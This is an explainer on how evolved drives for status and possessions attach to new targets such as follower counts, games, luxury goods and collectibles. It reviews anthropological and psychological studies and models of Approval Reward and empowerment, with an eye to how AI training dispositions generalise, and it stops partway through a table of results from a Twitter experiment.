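# How drives for status and possessions attach to new targets: follower counts, games, luxury goods, collectibles, and the lesson for AI

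## What are the drives for status and possessions, and what did they do for our ancestors?

In psychology, a drive is a lasting disposition to find certain outcomes rewarding and to work for them. Hunger and thirst are the plainest examples. Psychologists and anthropologists have proposed two others that would shape much of social and economic life. One is a drive for status, a person's standing in a group as shown by the respect, attention and deference others give them. The other is a drive for possessions, or acquisitiveness, which is a tendency to gather and keep more things than current use requires.

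Both drives now seem to attach to kinds of objects and scores that did not exist when the drives formed, a pattern we can call retargeting. People compete over follower counts and positions in online games, pay large sums for designer handbags, and fill albums with trading cards. AI researchers are interested in this pattern because an AI system also acquires its dispositions in one setting, its training, and then acts in others.

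Whether people show the pattern depends on what the two drives are and whether ancestral conditions produced them. The evidence that they did is fairly good for status but much thinner for possessions.

### What a drive responds to, and why it exists

Someone takes a second helping because she is hungry or likes the taste, without considering how the meal will affect the number of her descendants. People feel hunger at all because ancestors who felt it ate, survived and left more descendants than those who did not. Biologists call the first kind of explanation proximate (what triggers the behaviour and what it feels like) and the second ultimate (why the mechanism spread). The claim that status-seeking evolved because it increased reproduction is an ultimate explanation, so it does not imply that status-seekers want children.

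Ultimate explanations account for a trait by its effect on inclusive fitness, a measure the biologist W. D. Hamilton introduced in 1964 to explain why animals help their kin even when this reduces their own number of offspring. Inclusive fitness is the number of offspring an individual would have without others' help, plus the individual's effect on the number of offspring its relatives have, weighted by genetic relatedness (one half for a full sibling, one eighth for a first cousin). A gene for helping spreads when rB > C, where r is the relatedness, B the relative's gain in offspring and C the helper's loss. The studies below mostly measure people's own mating and children, so only the individual's own offspring matter much here.

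An adaptation is a trait that exists in its present form because it raised the inclusive fitness of the ancestors who carried it. The definition concerns only the past, so an adaptation can do its bearer no good now. One way this happens is evolutionary mismatch, in which an inherited trait operates in an environment that differs from the one in which it evolved.

Sugar is an everyday example. The Hadza, hunter-gatherers of northern Tanzania, are often hungry. *Evolutionary Origins of the Endowment Effect* (Apicella, Azevedo and colleagues, 2014) reports that they enjoy sweet tastes and often ask visiting researchers for sweet foods. Where sweetness comes from honey and ripe fruit, a strong liking for it steers people toward scarce calories. In a town where sugar is plentiful, the same liking leads people to eat more of it than is good for them.

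A mismatch explanation of the drive for status or possessions needs evidence that the drive benefited people in ancestral environments. Nobody can observe those environments, so researchers study people whose lives resemble our ancestors' in some respects, chiefly foragers, herders and small-scale farmers. The comparison is imperfect because living foragers have neighbours, governments and sometimes tourists, and they may occupy poorer land than early humans did.

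### Prestige and dominance

*The evolution of prestige* (Henrich and Gil-White, 2001) distinguishes dominance, which is status a person takes by force or threat, from prestige, which is status others give freely for skill or usefulness. Most later work on status uses this distinction.

Dominance is familiar from other primates. Prestige is harder to explain, because people defer to those who have it without having reason to fear them. *The evolution of prestige* traces this deference to the fact that humans learn much of what they need from one another. A learner does better by copying the most successful hunter than by copying at random, and copying well requires spending time close to the person being copied. Learners who flattered and deferred to skilled people got that time, so the disposition to do so spread. On this account, skilled people received deference in return for letting others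 learn from them, and a person who wanted prestige and earned it would have gained from that deference.

Theorists disagree about whether both routes still work in human groups. In competence models, people grant status only to those they see as valuable to the group, while in conflict models status comes from intimidation. In dual-pathway models, either route is enough on its own. Durkee, Lukaszewski and Buss (2020), in *Psychological foundations of human status allocation*, compared the three. They first used ratings from 2,751 people in 14 countries, including Eritrea, Japan, Poland and Zimbabwe, of how far each of 240 behaviours, traits and events (such as being physically strong, doing work for charity, or being unreliable) would raise or lower a man's or a woman's status in the eyes of peers. Another 425 Americans, whose instructions did not mention status, then rated the same 240 items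 on one of four dimensions: the person's apparent ability to benefit others, willingness to benefit them, ability to harm them, or willingness to harm them.

On its own, each of the four ratings correlated with higher status. In a regression that included all four, the ability and the willingness to benefit others still had strong effects, with standardised coefficients between 0.28 and 0.60. The ability to inflict costs had a small effect for men (0.11) and one not distinguishable from zero for women (0.06). Willingness to inflict costs had no reliable effect for either sex. Being dangerous therefore earned status mainly when it also made someone useful, as with a leader who can defend the group. The authors concluded that their data gave the dual-pathway model little support.

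Deference out of fear could be common and still hardly show in this study's ratings, because the status question asked about "status and reputation", and people who answer that question will probably name what they admire. In addition, most of the raters in the 14 countries were college students, and only Americans judged which traits signal benefit or harm.

Studies of how people behave give somewhat more reason to think that dominance still benefits some people. In *Social and economic consequences of prestige and dominance*, a preprint, Redhead, Hurtado Manyoma and colleagues (2025) asked 496 people in four rural Colombian communities to name neighbours they saw as prestigious or dominant. The participants then played games in which they could give money to named neighbours, take it from them, or pay to punish them by reducing what they had. Prestigious people had more friends, received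 more and were punished less. Dominant people also had more friends and received more, but their neighbours feared and distrusted them and singled them out for taking and punishment. Among the Tsimane, forager-farmers in the Bolivian Amazon, both kinds of status were associated with more children within marriage, but only prestige was associated with fewer child deaths, according to *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project*.

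### Did status pay in children?

One objection to an evolved status drive is that if people lived for most of their history in bands without chiefs or inherited wealth, high standing may have brought few extra children. Selection for wanting it would then have been weak until farming created large inequalities. von Rueden and Jaeggi (2016), in *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies*, tested this "egalitarianism hypothesis" by pooling 288 statistical associations from 46 studies, all of them about men. The studies measured status as physical formidability, hunting skill, material wealth or political influence. They measured reproductive success as surviving offspring, births, child deaths, mating success or the "quality" of wives (their age or productivity, for instance).

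The overall effect was 0.19, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.31. This figure is a transformed correlation, but the transformation makes almost no difference at this size, so status accounts for a little under 4% of the variation between men. The hypothesis predicts a smaller effect among foragers than among farmers and herders, but the comparison does not support this.

| Group | Effect of male status | 95% interval | Results pooled |
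|---|---|---|---|
| Foragers | 0.18 | 0.05 to 0.32 | 64 |
| Horticulturalists | 0.17 | 0.03 to 0.31 | 108 |
| Agriculturalists | 0.18 | 0.05 to 0.34 | 101 |
| Pastoralists | 0.29 | 0.10 to 0.44 | 15 |
| Nonhuman primates (mating success only) | 0.80 | 0.43 to 1.19 | 53 |

Nor did it matter which measure of status a study had used. Marriage rules mattered more: the link between status and surviving children was about a third weaker in monogamous societies. Humans as a whole sit far below other primates, by a factor of about four. (Durkee and colleagues, citing the same analysis, put the gap at about fifteen times. One gets near that figure by comparing squared effects, which is presumably what they did.)

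An effect of 0.19 is small by everyday standards but large in evolutionary terms, because a modest advantage compounds over thousands of generations. However, the studies measured men's status, not their desire for it. To conclude that the desire for status evolved because high-status men had more children, we must also assume that men who wanted status more tended to get it, and that the desire was partly heritable. Causation could also sometimes run the other way, since a man with several wives and many grown sons has allies who can raise his status. The analysis also leaves out women. Von Rueden and Jaeggi note that women in such societies often have important roles in community decisions, and they describe women's status as an open area of research.

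### Wanting status for its own sake

Even if status benefited our ancestors, people might seek it only because it brings company or food, not for its own sake. To find out whether they want status for itself, Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015), in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, reviewed research from psychology, sociology, economics and public health. They defined status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that people give to someone who seems useful to their goals. This definition describes prestige, and they left out studies of dominance.

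One definition sets four criteria for a fundamental motive. Whether the motive is satisfied must affect long-term well-being and health, not just passing mood. It must drive many kinds of goal-directed behaviour. It must not derive from another motive, and it must appear across cultures, sexes, ages and personalities.

Research led by Anderson found that people with higher status in their friendship groups, workplaces and neighbourhoods reported greater well-being, with an average standardised coefficient of 0.45. Anderson also led research in which business students' well-being rose or fell with their status as they moved from the classroom to their first jobs. In one laboratory study, 88% of participants wanted the first or second rank in their group. A meta-analysis of 208 stress studies found that tasks in which others might judge a person badly produced cortisol responses more than three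 times as strong as tasks without that risk.

Anderson and colleagues argue against the idea that people seek status in order to belong, the rival explanation they take most seriously. They note that status still predicted well-being and self-esteem after researchers controlled for social acceptance. People also protect their status in ways that don't make them more popular. For example, they avoid asking for help, although asking can make others like them more.

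The evidence for universality is the weakest of the four, and Anderson and colleagues call the cross-cultural research scant. Their broadest evidence is a survey of more than 60,000 people in 123 countries, in which feeling respected was associated with well-being in every region. But the survey asked whether people felt treated with respect and proud of something. Everyone in a village can be treated with respect without outranking the others, so the survey is only loose evidence of a desire for rank. Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides (2018) also found that seeing one's status as high was good for well-being, but aspiring to high status was not.

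Anderson and colleagues give two reasons to expect a status motive. One is evolutionary history, and the other is that high status brings influence, attention and scarce goods in all societies, which would teach people to want it even if they had not inherited the desire. The four criteria support a basic and widespread motive, but they cannot show whether it is inherited or learned. An evolved drive becomes the more likely explanation only when we add the link between status and number of children, which also appears among foragers.

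### The thinner case for possessions

Mobile foragers have little opportunity to accumulate possessions. Apicella and colleagues, whose account of Hadza equality draws on the anthropologist James Woodburn, describe camps of about 30 people that move every four to six weeks. The Hadza own what they can carry, such as bows, knives and animal skins. They do not store food, and they divide what comes into camp almost evenly among everyone there, kin or not. If someone has two knives, people with fewer will demand the spare. Apicella and colleagues compare this to "nearly 100 percent taxation and redistribution". Since a surplus brings its owner no lasting benefit under these rules, it is hard to see how wanting one would have raised anyone's fitness.

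A forager with a surplus can gain standing by giving it away. Von Rueden and Jaeggi cite research in which the best hunters attracted more sharing partners, allies and wives. *Polygyny without wealth*, a study of BaYaka foragers in central Africa, similarly found that men who were more popular in a gift-giving game were more likely to have more than one wife, and that men with more than one wife had more living children for their age.

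Foragers also keep each other's status in check. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm's account of forager equality centres on levelling, in which people form coalitions against anyone who tries to dominate them. Among the !Kung of the Kalahari, Jaeggi says in *Status drives men's reproductive success across non-industrial world* (2016), custom forbids a hunter to brag about his success. The ban suggests that some hunters would otherwise boast, so levelling is compatible with a status drive and is even weak evidence for one. Demand sharing is not similar evidence for a drive to hoard, because a neighbour who asks for someone's second knife may simply need a knife.

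The most direct experiment concerns the endowment effect, the tendency to value a thing more once one owns it. In the classic version, students received either a mug or a chocolate bar and could swap it for the other. About 90% kept what they had, though students who chose freely between the two split evenly. Apicella and colleagues ran a version of this with 91 Hadza adults from eight camps. Forty-six lived near the village of Mangola, where safari tourists had begun to visit often and buy bows and arrows from the Hadza. The other 45 lived in areas that tourists rarely reached. Each person did one trial with packets of biscuits and one with lighters. In each trial, the experimenter gave them one of two similar items at random and offered to exchange it for the other. People with no attachment to their item should therefore trade about half the time.

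The isolated Hadza traded 53% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from half, while those near the village of Mangola traded 25% of the time. The researchers thought it unlikely that possessive people had moved toward the village. Only 3.8% of the social ties they could trace among three camps near Mangola and two on the far side of the lake connected the two groups. Among camps in the same region, distance from the village also made no difference to trading, although migration should be easier from nearer camps.

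The authors warn against concluding that markets cause the endowment effect, because the Hadza near Mangola had encountered new goods, paid work and foreign visitors all at once. The effective sample is also small, because exposure varied between camps and there were only eight. When the authors added distance to the regression, the result became only marginally significant. They also leave open the possibility that the endowment effect is an ancient trait that forager life suppresses. Some experiments have found it in capuchin monkeys, and in chimpanzees for food and for tools they could use immediately.

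Being attached to what one has is different from wanting more. A person might readily trade away a lighter and still like to own twenty. The experiment therefore doesn't test acquisitiveness, and shows only that one familiar form of possessiveness can be absent in people who live by foraging. Some foragers did build up wealth. Settled groups on the west coast of North America recognised chiefs, and in western North America men had more wives where groups held fishing sites as private property. This pattern could reflect an inherited tendency that appears once people can store and defend goods. It could equally reflect people learning what property is good for, or a status drive that uses goods where they confer rank. None of the studies here can distinguish between these explanations.

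Four modern arenas, or settings where people can be ranked or can accumulate something, give these drives targets that no forager camp offered. Social media platforms show a public count of followers and approval beside each user's name. Games and rating systems turn performance into a rank that strangers can see. Luxury markets sell goods whose price and label other people recognise. Collecting, whether of stamps, sneakers or digital items, lets people pile up objects they may never use, and it is the arena where the doubt about whether our ancestors had a drive to accumulate matters most.

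## Why does a drive attach to something new instead of going quiet?

The status drive formed among people who all knew one another, so it might have stayed fixed on the respect of kin and neighbours and never responded to new arenas such as follower counts. It would then have been dormant, meaning that it persisted but nothing in the new environment set it off. Drives go dormant often enough in other animals that the human pattern needs an explanation.

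### What becomes of a trait when its environment changes

Biologists say that selection on a trait has relaxed when whatever favoured the trait weakens or disappears. Lahti, Johnson and colleagues (2009) reviewed such cases in *Relaxed selection in the wild* and found that some traits vanish fairly quickly while others last almost unchanged for very long periods. A trait tends to disappear sooner if it takes a lot of resources to maintain, and to persist if it takes few or also serves another function.

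Ground squirrels show both fading and dormancy. California ground squirrels harass rattlesnakes by kicking sand at them and waving their tails. The psychologist Richard Coss and his colleagues found that squirrels from places that had been free of snakes for many thousands of years still treated snakes as dangerous, because their wariness had lain dormant. Arctic ground squirrels, whose ancestors lived without snakes for millions of years, cope with them much less competently, so the trait has faded in that lineage.

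A trait can also respond to the wrong thing. Adult mayflies find water by the horizontally polarised light reflected from its surface. Dry asphalt reflects light in a similar way, so female mayflies lay their eggs on roads, where the eggs die. *Ecological and evolutionary traps* (Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman, 2002) calls this an evolutionary trap. After a sudden change in the environment, a cue that once led animals to good choices leads them to bad ones, even though better options are available.

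Asphalt can polarise light more strongly than water, which makes it a supernormal stimulus, an exaggerated cue that draws a stronger response than the natural one. The ethologist Niko Tinbergen made the idea famous through experiments with birds. Oystercatchers tried to brood a giant dummy egg instead of their own, and herring gull chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of a parent's head.

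Other animals attach to new targets without harm. Chimney swifts used to nest in hollow trees, and most of them moved into chimneys after North American settlers cleared forests and built houses. A chimney works well as a nest site because, like a hollow tree, it is a dark vertical shaft. The mayfly's attachment to roads is the same kind of retargeting, except that a road doesn't do the old target's job. Whether follower counts and handbags are more like the chimney or the road depends on what they do for people's lives and families.

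Fading takes many generations, so it can't explain much about the human drives. Social media are younger than many of their users, and farming began only some four hundred generations ago. Status also kept its benefit, which von Rueden and Jaeggi found among farmers and herders as well as foragers. The drive for status could therefore realistically only go dormant or attach to a new target. Possessiveness may have been dormant in some groups. If forager life suppresses an inherited endowment effect, as Apicella and colleagues thought possible, something about the tourist trade near Mangola brought it out.

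### Triggers that are broader than their purpose

One explanation for why drives attach to new targets is that inherited mechanisms have loose triggers, so new things set them off by accident. The anthropologist Dan Sperber distinguished a mental mechanism's proper domain, the inputs that selection shaped it to handle, from its actual domain, all the inputs that set it off. If people inherit a readiness to attend to faces, the proper domain is real faces, and the actual domain also includes masks, cartoons and the fronts of cars.

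Steven Byrnes, an AI-safety researcher who studies the brain's motivational systems, writes in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* that he expects innate detectors to be crude. He locates many of them in the superior colliculus, a part of the brainstem that he thinks is too small and low-resolution for good image processing. The human genome also has only about 25,000 genes, which seems too few to specify a reliable detector for something as varied as a tree. Some evidence suggests that the innate human "face detector" responds to three dark blobs in a rough triangle. Mice have a detector for incoming birds that responds to any dark blob expanding in the upper part of the visual field.

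The economist Robin Hanson argues in *We Moderns Are Status-Mad* that selection can only distinguish between two behavioural rules if they lead to different behaviour in environments that actually occur. Suppose water always had one particular smell and feel. An animal could identify it equally well by either, so which rule it inherited would be a matter of chance. If a liquid then appeared that smelled like water but felt different, some animals would drink it and others would not, and nobody could have predicted which from their earlier behaviour. Mayflies that mistake roads for water are a real example. A mayfly that also checked for wetness would leave the road alone, but for most of the insects' history the extra check would have made little difference.

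Hanson himself proposes that people judge their overall standing in the larger community by their absolute wealth. Before the industrial revolution, he says, average wealth rarely differed much between societies for long, so a person with high absolute wealth usually did outrank most others. Industrial growth has since given almost everyone in a rich country the wealth that once marked high rank, so by the inherited rule almost everyone there has high status. Hanson finds that modern people behave much as high-status people and animals did in the past. They live longer (high-ranking primates suffer less stress), fight less, go to school for longer, and have fewer children because they invest in status first. They also compete harder for status, because people who already have status gain more from getting more of it.

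Hanson's assumption would explain many trends, but he chose it knowing them, and each has rival explanations. One reader replied that poor people may fight harder over property because losing it could kill them, which would explain why violence falls with wealth without anybody being mistaken about rank. The proposal also fits foragers badly, since nobody in a Hadza camp has enough wealth to reveal rank. Hanson added later that members of a small band knew their standing from direct contact, so a wealth rule may have become useful only in farming communities of around a thousand people. That would give it at most about ten thousand years to evolve. He also conceded that his account of small families needs some cue that told ancient kings to start having many children and that modern people don't encounter. The argument about smell and feel doesn't depend on Hanson's assumption.

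Loose triggers explain a gull chick pecking at a rod better than they explain the appeal of follower counts, because a count doesn't look or sound like a neighbour's respect. Signs of standing can include a seat at a school lunch table, the size of a hunter's antelope or a part in a film, and a boast that raises someone's standing in one society lowers it among the !Kung. No simple visual or auditory template would cover all these. In sexual attraction, by contrast, people respond to particular visible features, and they usually go on finding someone attractive after learning that the person is infertile. If the status drive has an innate trigger, it must be more abstract than a shape or a sound, or must get its inputs from learning.

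### A fixed reward and a general learner

Byrnes's own account combines an innate trigger with learning. He models the brain as a reinforcement learner, a system that tries actions, receives reward or punishment, and becomes more likely to repeat what brought reward. Innate reward is what the brain treats as good without learning, such as sweetness or relief from pain. Learned value is what the brain comes to treat as good because it predicts innate reward, as the rustle of a sweet wrapper does. Byrnes proposes that one innate reward concerns other people's feelings about oneself, and he calls it Approval Reward. In the case of a girl who shows a drawing to an older cousin she admires, it would work like this:

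1. The cousin smiles. To recognise the smile as pleasure, the girl's brain briefly represents that pleasure, using the same concept of happiness that it applies to her own feelings.
2. A circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem detects this brief echo while the girl's attention is on her cousin. If she regards the cousin as a friend, the cousin's good feeling about her produces reward, and a bad feeling would produce punishment.
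3. The strength of the signal depends on how much the cousin matters to her, which Byrnes ties to the physiological arousal she feels during the encounter. A smile from an idol is therefore worth more than one from a stranger.
4. The reward trains the rest of her brain, and drawing, and showing people drawings, acquire learned value. Had her cousin admired skateboarding, she would have learned to value that.
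5. The circuit also responds to situations that resemble real approval. When the girl draws alone and pictures her cousin's reaction, she gets a fainter version of the same reward.

In step 4 the girl learns what leads to a reward that stays the same, whereas in step 5 more things come to set off the innate reward itself, because the circuit takes some of its inputs from concepts she has learned. Byrnes uses the process in step 5 to explain online status. He thinks the reward has to start with people meeting in person but then extends to situations with a similar meaning, such as messages between people who have never seen each other's faces. An upvote could therefore be directly rewarding to someone who understands it as a sign of being liked. He guesses that people imagine how they look to others perhaps 10,000 times a day, and that the feeling we call pride is often the faint reward from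 doing so.

On this account, people can pursue status without having a concept of it. A boy may want to sit with the popular children and dream of being a film star without seeing any connection between the two. In both cases he imagines a future in which people like him, and imagining it brings reward. Byrnes derives credit-seeking, blame-avoidance and norm-following directly from the same reward, rather than treating them as ways of gaining prestige. *Social status part 2/2* suggests that a drive to feel liked or admired leads people to pursue prestige, while a separate drive to feel feared leads them to pursue dominance.

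People can also come to enjoy an activity largely because others enjoy it, so a group may end up caring intensely about almost anything. This seems circular, since someone must have cared about the thing before anyone could win approval for it. A reader raised a version of this problem about punishment. If nobody yet punished rule-breakers, no one would expect to win approval by doing so. Byrnes answered that people begin by liking and disliking things for ordinary reasons and getting angry with those who thwart them. Others then notice that anger at an action reveals what a person values, and begin to display anger where the people they admire will approve. By the same logic, a score would first have to accompany something people already cared about, such as a friend's attention or a strong performance.

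Byrnes's evidence that the reward is innate comes mostly from general observation. In *[Valence series] 4. Valence & Liking / Admiring* he points out that children seek admiration early and reliably, that people differ in how much they care about it, and that most people can't stop caring even where nothing else depends on it. He also argues from sociopaths, some of whom seem to handle social life by learned strategy alone. They often try to win favours by making others pity them, a tactic most people dislike because being pitied doesn't bring admiration. Byrnes has since disowned much of that essay, but in May 2026 he wrote that he was more confident than ever that an innate drive lies behind the wish to feel liked. He acknowledges that, as far as he knows, nobody has yet found the groups of neurons that would mark another person as friend or enemy. His example of sociopaths also rests on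 an impression of a small and unusual group.

*Rethinking Norm Psychology* (Heyes, 2024) disputes the view, held by many evolutionary researchers, that genetic evolution equipped people with mechanisms specifically for learning and enforcing social rules. Supporters of that view cite three-year-olds who protest when a puppet performs an action differently from an adult, and adults who pay to punish cheats in anonymous games. Heyes argues that norm-following depends partly on inherited learning processes that do many jobs in many species, and partly on a way of thinking about rules that children build up through social interaction, which she calls a "cognitive gadget". If she is right, at least one of the behaviours that Byrnes attributes to Approval Reward has a less specialised explanation. But a general learner still needs something to learn from, and that could include praise that is rewarding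 from birth. Heyes's argument is also about rules, so it has little bearing on the wish for admiration.

### Status as a means to almost anything

Perhaps people need no special reward for approval or status, because any capable learner would discover that status is useful. Anderson and colleagues also allowed for this possibility. Jacob Cannell, who writes about neuroscience and AI and whose views Byrnes was answering, develops the idea in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*. He derives the desires for power, knowledge, status and fun from a single objective, empowerment, which roughly means having many ways to affect the future. His main exceptions are sexual attraction and love between family members and allies.

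Klyubin and colleagues gave empowerment a mathematical definition in 2005. In the version that uses states of the world, it is

E = max I(A; S′)

where A is the agent's action (or sequence of actions), S′ is the state of the world some time later, and I is mutual information, the amount that knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the later state. The maximum is over all the ways of choosing among the available actions. If actions have certain outcomes, E is simply the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. As an illustration, take an agent on a grid that can stay put or move one square in four directions. In the middle of a room it can reach five squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits. In a corner it can reach three, which gives 1.6 bits, and in a sealed cell it can reach only the square it is on, which gives zero. Cannell reports that artificial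 agents built to maximise approximations of E move to the centre of rooms, use keys and escape predators, although no one rewards them for any of these things.

Much of what a person can bring about depends on other people. Cannell describes a child who learns to control its limbs, then finds that its parents' beliefs and moods also determine what happens. The same general learning signal drives the child to influence both, because it works the same way for a limb's position and a parent's opinion. A wish for status would then appear early in everyone without any gene for it. This would also explain why the drive attaches to new targets. A large following gives a person more ways to affect events, so they would want it for the same reason they want allies. Cannell calls video games "empowerment superstimuli" because they give players an unusually strong sense of control. He also cites research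 in which empowerment explained people's behaviour in games better than the games' own scores did.

Byrnes agrees that a sensible person who wanted more options would seek friends, money and high status. He doubts that the desires arise this way, partly because infants cannot work out what will empower them. Even an adult's decision to carry lock picks depends on whether they will spend the day in a city or on a mountain. Newborn bats flap their arms, unlike newborn humans, although flapping is of no immediate use to either. Byrnes concludes that each species inherits specific urges to practise what it will later need. Cannell replies that an agent maximising its options in a bat's body would soon discover flapping, that human babies do flail their limbs, and that the difference comes mostly from arm structure.

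Adults also do things that increase their power without knowing it. A reputation for a quick temper deters people from taking advantage, but hot-tempered people don't usually lose their temper for that reason. Byrnes points out that people avoid falling off cliffs partly because they understand what would happen, and partly because they inherit a fear of heights that evolved because falls kill. Sometimes only one of these applies. People avoid loaded guns because they understand the danger, since nobody inherits a fear of guns, but they may refuse to touch a large spider even when they know it is harmless. Byrnes thinks people inherit the desire for admiration, as they do the fear of spiders, and that experience adds to it.

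He also points out that people differ in how much they care about status. He is fairly sure that these differences depend far more on genes than on family upbringing and have little to do with intelligence, a pattern he would not expect if everyone merely learned that status is useful. Cannell answers that genes could influence a general learner's settings, such as how strongly it weighs curiosity against control, and so produce children who care more about ideas than about popularity. If so, heritability alone would be compatible with either view.

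Cases where status is useless are more informative. People feel envy and anger towards fictional characters, and embarrassment in front of strangers they will never meet again. A learner that cared only about its options should lose interest in such cases. The argument is strong, but Byrnes concedes that it isn't conclusive, because people may learn the rough rule that status is useful without learning the exceptions. His more basic objection is that calling the status drive an approximation of empowerment gives almost no information about what the drive responds to. An approximation can also fail in an unfamiliar environment, so the details of what people respond to matter most when the targets are new.

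For possessions, though, Byrnes himself relies on learning. He says he likes having money because he has used it to get many other things he likes, and he claims no innate drive for it. Such learning would explain the Hadza's behaviour as well as an inherited tendency does. People who sell bows to tourists have many more chances to learn that spare goods are worth having than people who give a spare knife to the first neighbour who demands it.

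### What fades when the praise stops

Simple arithmetic shows why it matters whether a new target has only learned value or sets off innate reward itself. In a standard learning rule, the brain keeps an estimate V of how good an event is, and after each occurrence it moves the estimate part of the way towards the reward that followed:

new V = old V + 0.1 × (reward − old V)

The 0.1 is the learning rate. Suppose that praise is worth 1 and follows half of all upvotes, and that an upvote starts with no value. The average reward per upvote is then 0.5. On average, V rises to 0.05 after one upvote, 0.095 after two, and 0.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) after n. If praise then stops, V shrinks by a tenth with every further upvote.

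In the table's second case, each upvote itself also triggers a small innate reward of 0.2, as step 5 of Byrnes's account would allow. The average reward is then 0.7 while praise continues and 0.2 once it stops.

| Stage | V with learned value only | V if the upvote also brings innate reward of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| After 10 upvotes, half followed by praise | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| After 20 upvotes, half followed by praise | 0.44 | 0.61 |
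| After 20 more, without praise | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| After 40 more, without praise | 0.01 | 0.21 |

A target's value fades towards nothing once the praise behind it stops, unless the target also sets off innate reward, in which case its value falls to the level of that reward and stays there. Byrnes reached a similar conclusion about admiration. He used to think that if a skateboarder he admired made skateboarding seem good, he would permanently come to value doing it himself. He now thinks the effect is temporary, because he gets no innate reward from picturing himself on the board, so his brain learns to value the skateboarder's skating but not his own.

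In this model, V falls by the same proportion per upvote whether praise used to follow every upvote or only half of them. But psychologists have long found that animals and people usually persist longer after occasional reward than after constant reward. Someone may therefore keep checking a silent account long after the model predicts indifference, even if upvotes have only learned value for them. Upvotes can also keep a learned value without praise if they predict something else people want, such as customers or invitations, as one would expect from Cannell's explanation.

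### Why the drives seldom stay dormant

A snake detector responds only to things that look like snakes. If Byrnes is right, the status drive responds to a person's belief that someone thinks well of them, and people can form that belief wherever they can communicate. Because this trigger is so abstract, the drive is unlikely to go quiet unless a person has no company, real or imagined. A drive to acquire things would be set off far less often if it responded only to, say, stores of food.

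Learning lets a drive attach to new things that predict a reward. A gull chick responds to a red rod because the rod happens to have the right colour and shape. A child can learn that a gold star, a league position or a brand of shoe predicts praise, even though these look nothing like a smile. People also create targets for one another in this way. Once an admired group cares about a particular style of jeans, the style brings approval, and newcomers learn to care about it too.

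Drives also differ in how easily they are satisfied. Hunger depends partly on neurons that are active when the body needs food and others that are active when it has had enough, so a meal reduces it. No one has described an equivalent for approval. Byrnes suggests that people may instead get used to approval, so that the usual amount loses most of its appeal and only more than that feels good. If so, someone with a thousand followers would soon feel much as she did with a hundred. Being liked by friends and family would not satisfy the desire for approval, and new sources of it would remain attractive. Byrnes offers this only as a possibility, but weak satiation of some kind would help explain why a drive can attach to new targets even after years of being fed.

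Finally, some people profit from supplying targets. Asphalt attracts mayflies by accident, whereas game studios and fashion houses are trying to attract customers. Tinbergen tested many dummies to find out what gull chicks would peck at, and a company can test badges, rankings and limited editions in the same way, keeping whatever holds people's interest. The company needs no theory of the status drive, since it can see from sales which versions work. The process is a little like natural selection, except that it operates over weeks and favours whatever sets off the drive, whether or not the result is good for the customer.

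Even so, most people are indifferent to most targets. Someone who checks her follower count every hour may have no interest in chess ratings or rare stamps. Any account of retargeting has to explain why people pursue some targets and not others, as well as why they pursue new ones at all.

### What would tell the accounts apart

Loose triggers, Approval Reward and empowerment could all be at work together. Each predicts that people will care about scores, but they differ on which scores and on what happens when one ingredient is missing.

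| Test | Loose triggers | Approval Reward | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| People learn that their followers are bots, and the count stays the same | Interest continues, because the cue is unchanged | Interest falls, though imagined approval may sustain some of it | Interest continues only if the count still brings money or influence |
| People gain influence that nobody will ever know about | Little appeal unless it comes with the usual cues | Little appeal beyond what the influence can buy | Strong appeal |
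| Admired people praise someone who can gain nothing by it | Appeal depends on the form of the praise | Strong appeal | Little appeal, except from habit |
| Children have had little chance to learn that approval is useful | They respond to the right cues anyway | They seek approval anyway | They seek it only as they learn what it brings |

The row about children is the hardest to test, because every child who survives has had attentive adults, and attention from adults is useful from the first day. Under Heyes's "poverty-wealth scheme" for such disputes, a skill is probably inherited if it appears where experience was too poor to teach it, and probably learned if it closely follows the amount of relevant experience. She notes that researchers on norms have rarely tested the rival theories against each other, and the same seems to be true of status. Direct evidence from the brain would help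 more. Byrnes has asked whether anyone knows of a site in the hypothalamus or brainstem where stimulation makes people feel high in status, and he knew of none.

The bot test is the most practical because an experimenter could run it on an ordinary online platform. It needs a control, because occasional praise makes any habit slow to fade. Each participant would also learn to expect praise, equally often, from a signal with no social meaning, such as a coloured light. If interest in both faded at the same rate after the praise stopped, the count probably had only learned value. If participants stayed interested in the count after losing interest in the light, and knew that neither could bring them anything further, the difference would be hard to explain by empowerment. An innate reward triggered by the count itself would be the more likely cause.

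## Why do people work for follower counts, ratings and ranks?

Some experiments already come close to the bot test. Researchers have changed real people's scores, companies have changed who can see those scores, and both have recorded what users did next. Ordinary records of online activity can't replace these experiments. When someone's followers and posts increase together, the records don't show whether gaining followers led the person to post more or posting more attracted the followers.

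Even if a higher score makes people work harder, status is only one possible reason. A large following can bring in money, and a good record on a programming site may impress employers. Players can also use a rating to see whether they are improving. Many people like getting better whether or not anyone is watching, a motive psychologists call mastery. Others may post every day out of habit and hardly look at the score.

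### Followers that nobody earned

In a 2011 draft of *Intrinsic versus Image-Related Motivations in Social Media*, Toubia and Stephen describe an experiment testing what people do when they gain followers without doing anything to earn them. They tracked 2,493 accounts on Twitter (now X) whose owners had no apparent financial reason to post, and picked 100 at random from the 1,355 that were active. Over fifty days in late 2009, they had 100 invented users, with names, profile pictures and regular tweets, follow the chosen accounts. By the end of the study, the median treated account had 85 more followers than the median control account.

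If a woman posts to attract followers because she wants other people to see that she has many, and each new follower matters a little less to her than the last, then giving her a hundred followers would leave her with less reason to post. If she posts because she enjoys telling people things, the extra followers should lead her to post more, because a bigger audience makes each post more worthwhile.

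Across all the accounts, about 41% of the people who received followers raised their posting rate, compared with 34% of the controls, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19). Splitting the accounts by their initial number of followers gave a more interesting pattern.

| Followers at the start | Posted more (given followers) | Posted more (controls) | Posted less (given followers) | Posted less (controls) |
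|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–12 | 28.6% | 20.5% | 23.8% | 18.5% |
| 13–26 | 63.2% | 35.0% | 15.8% | 37.0% |
| 27–61 | 55.6% | 37.0% | 27.8% | 42.6% |
| 62–245 | 20.0% | 45.1% | 70.0% | 47.4% |
| 246 or more | 40.0% | 37.5% | 50.0% | 57.4% |

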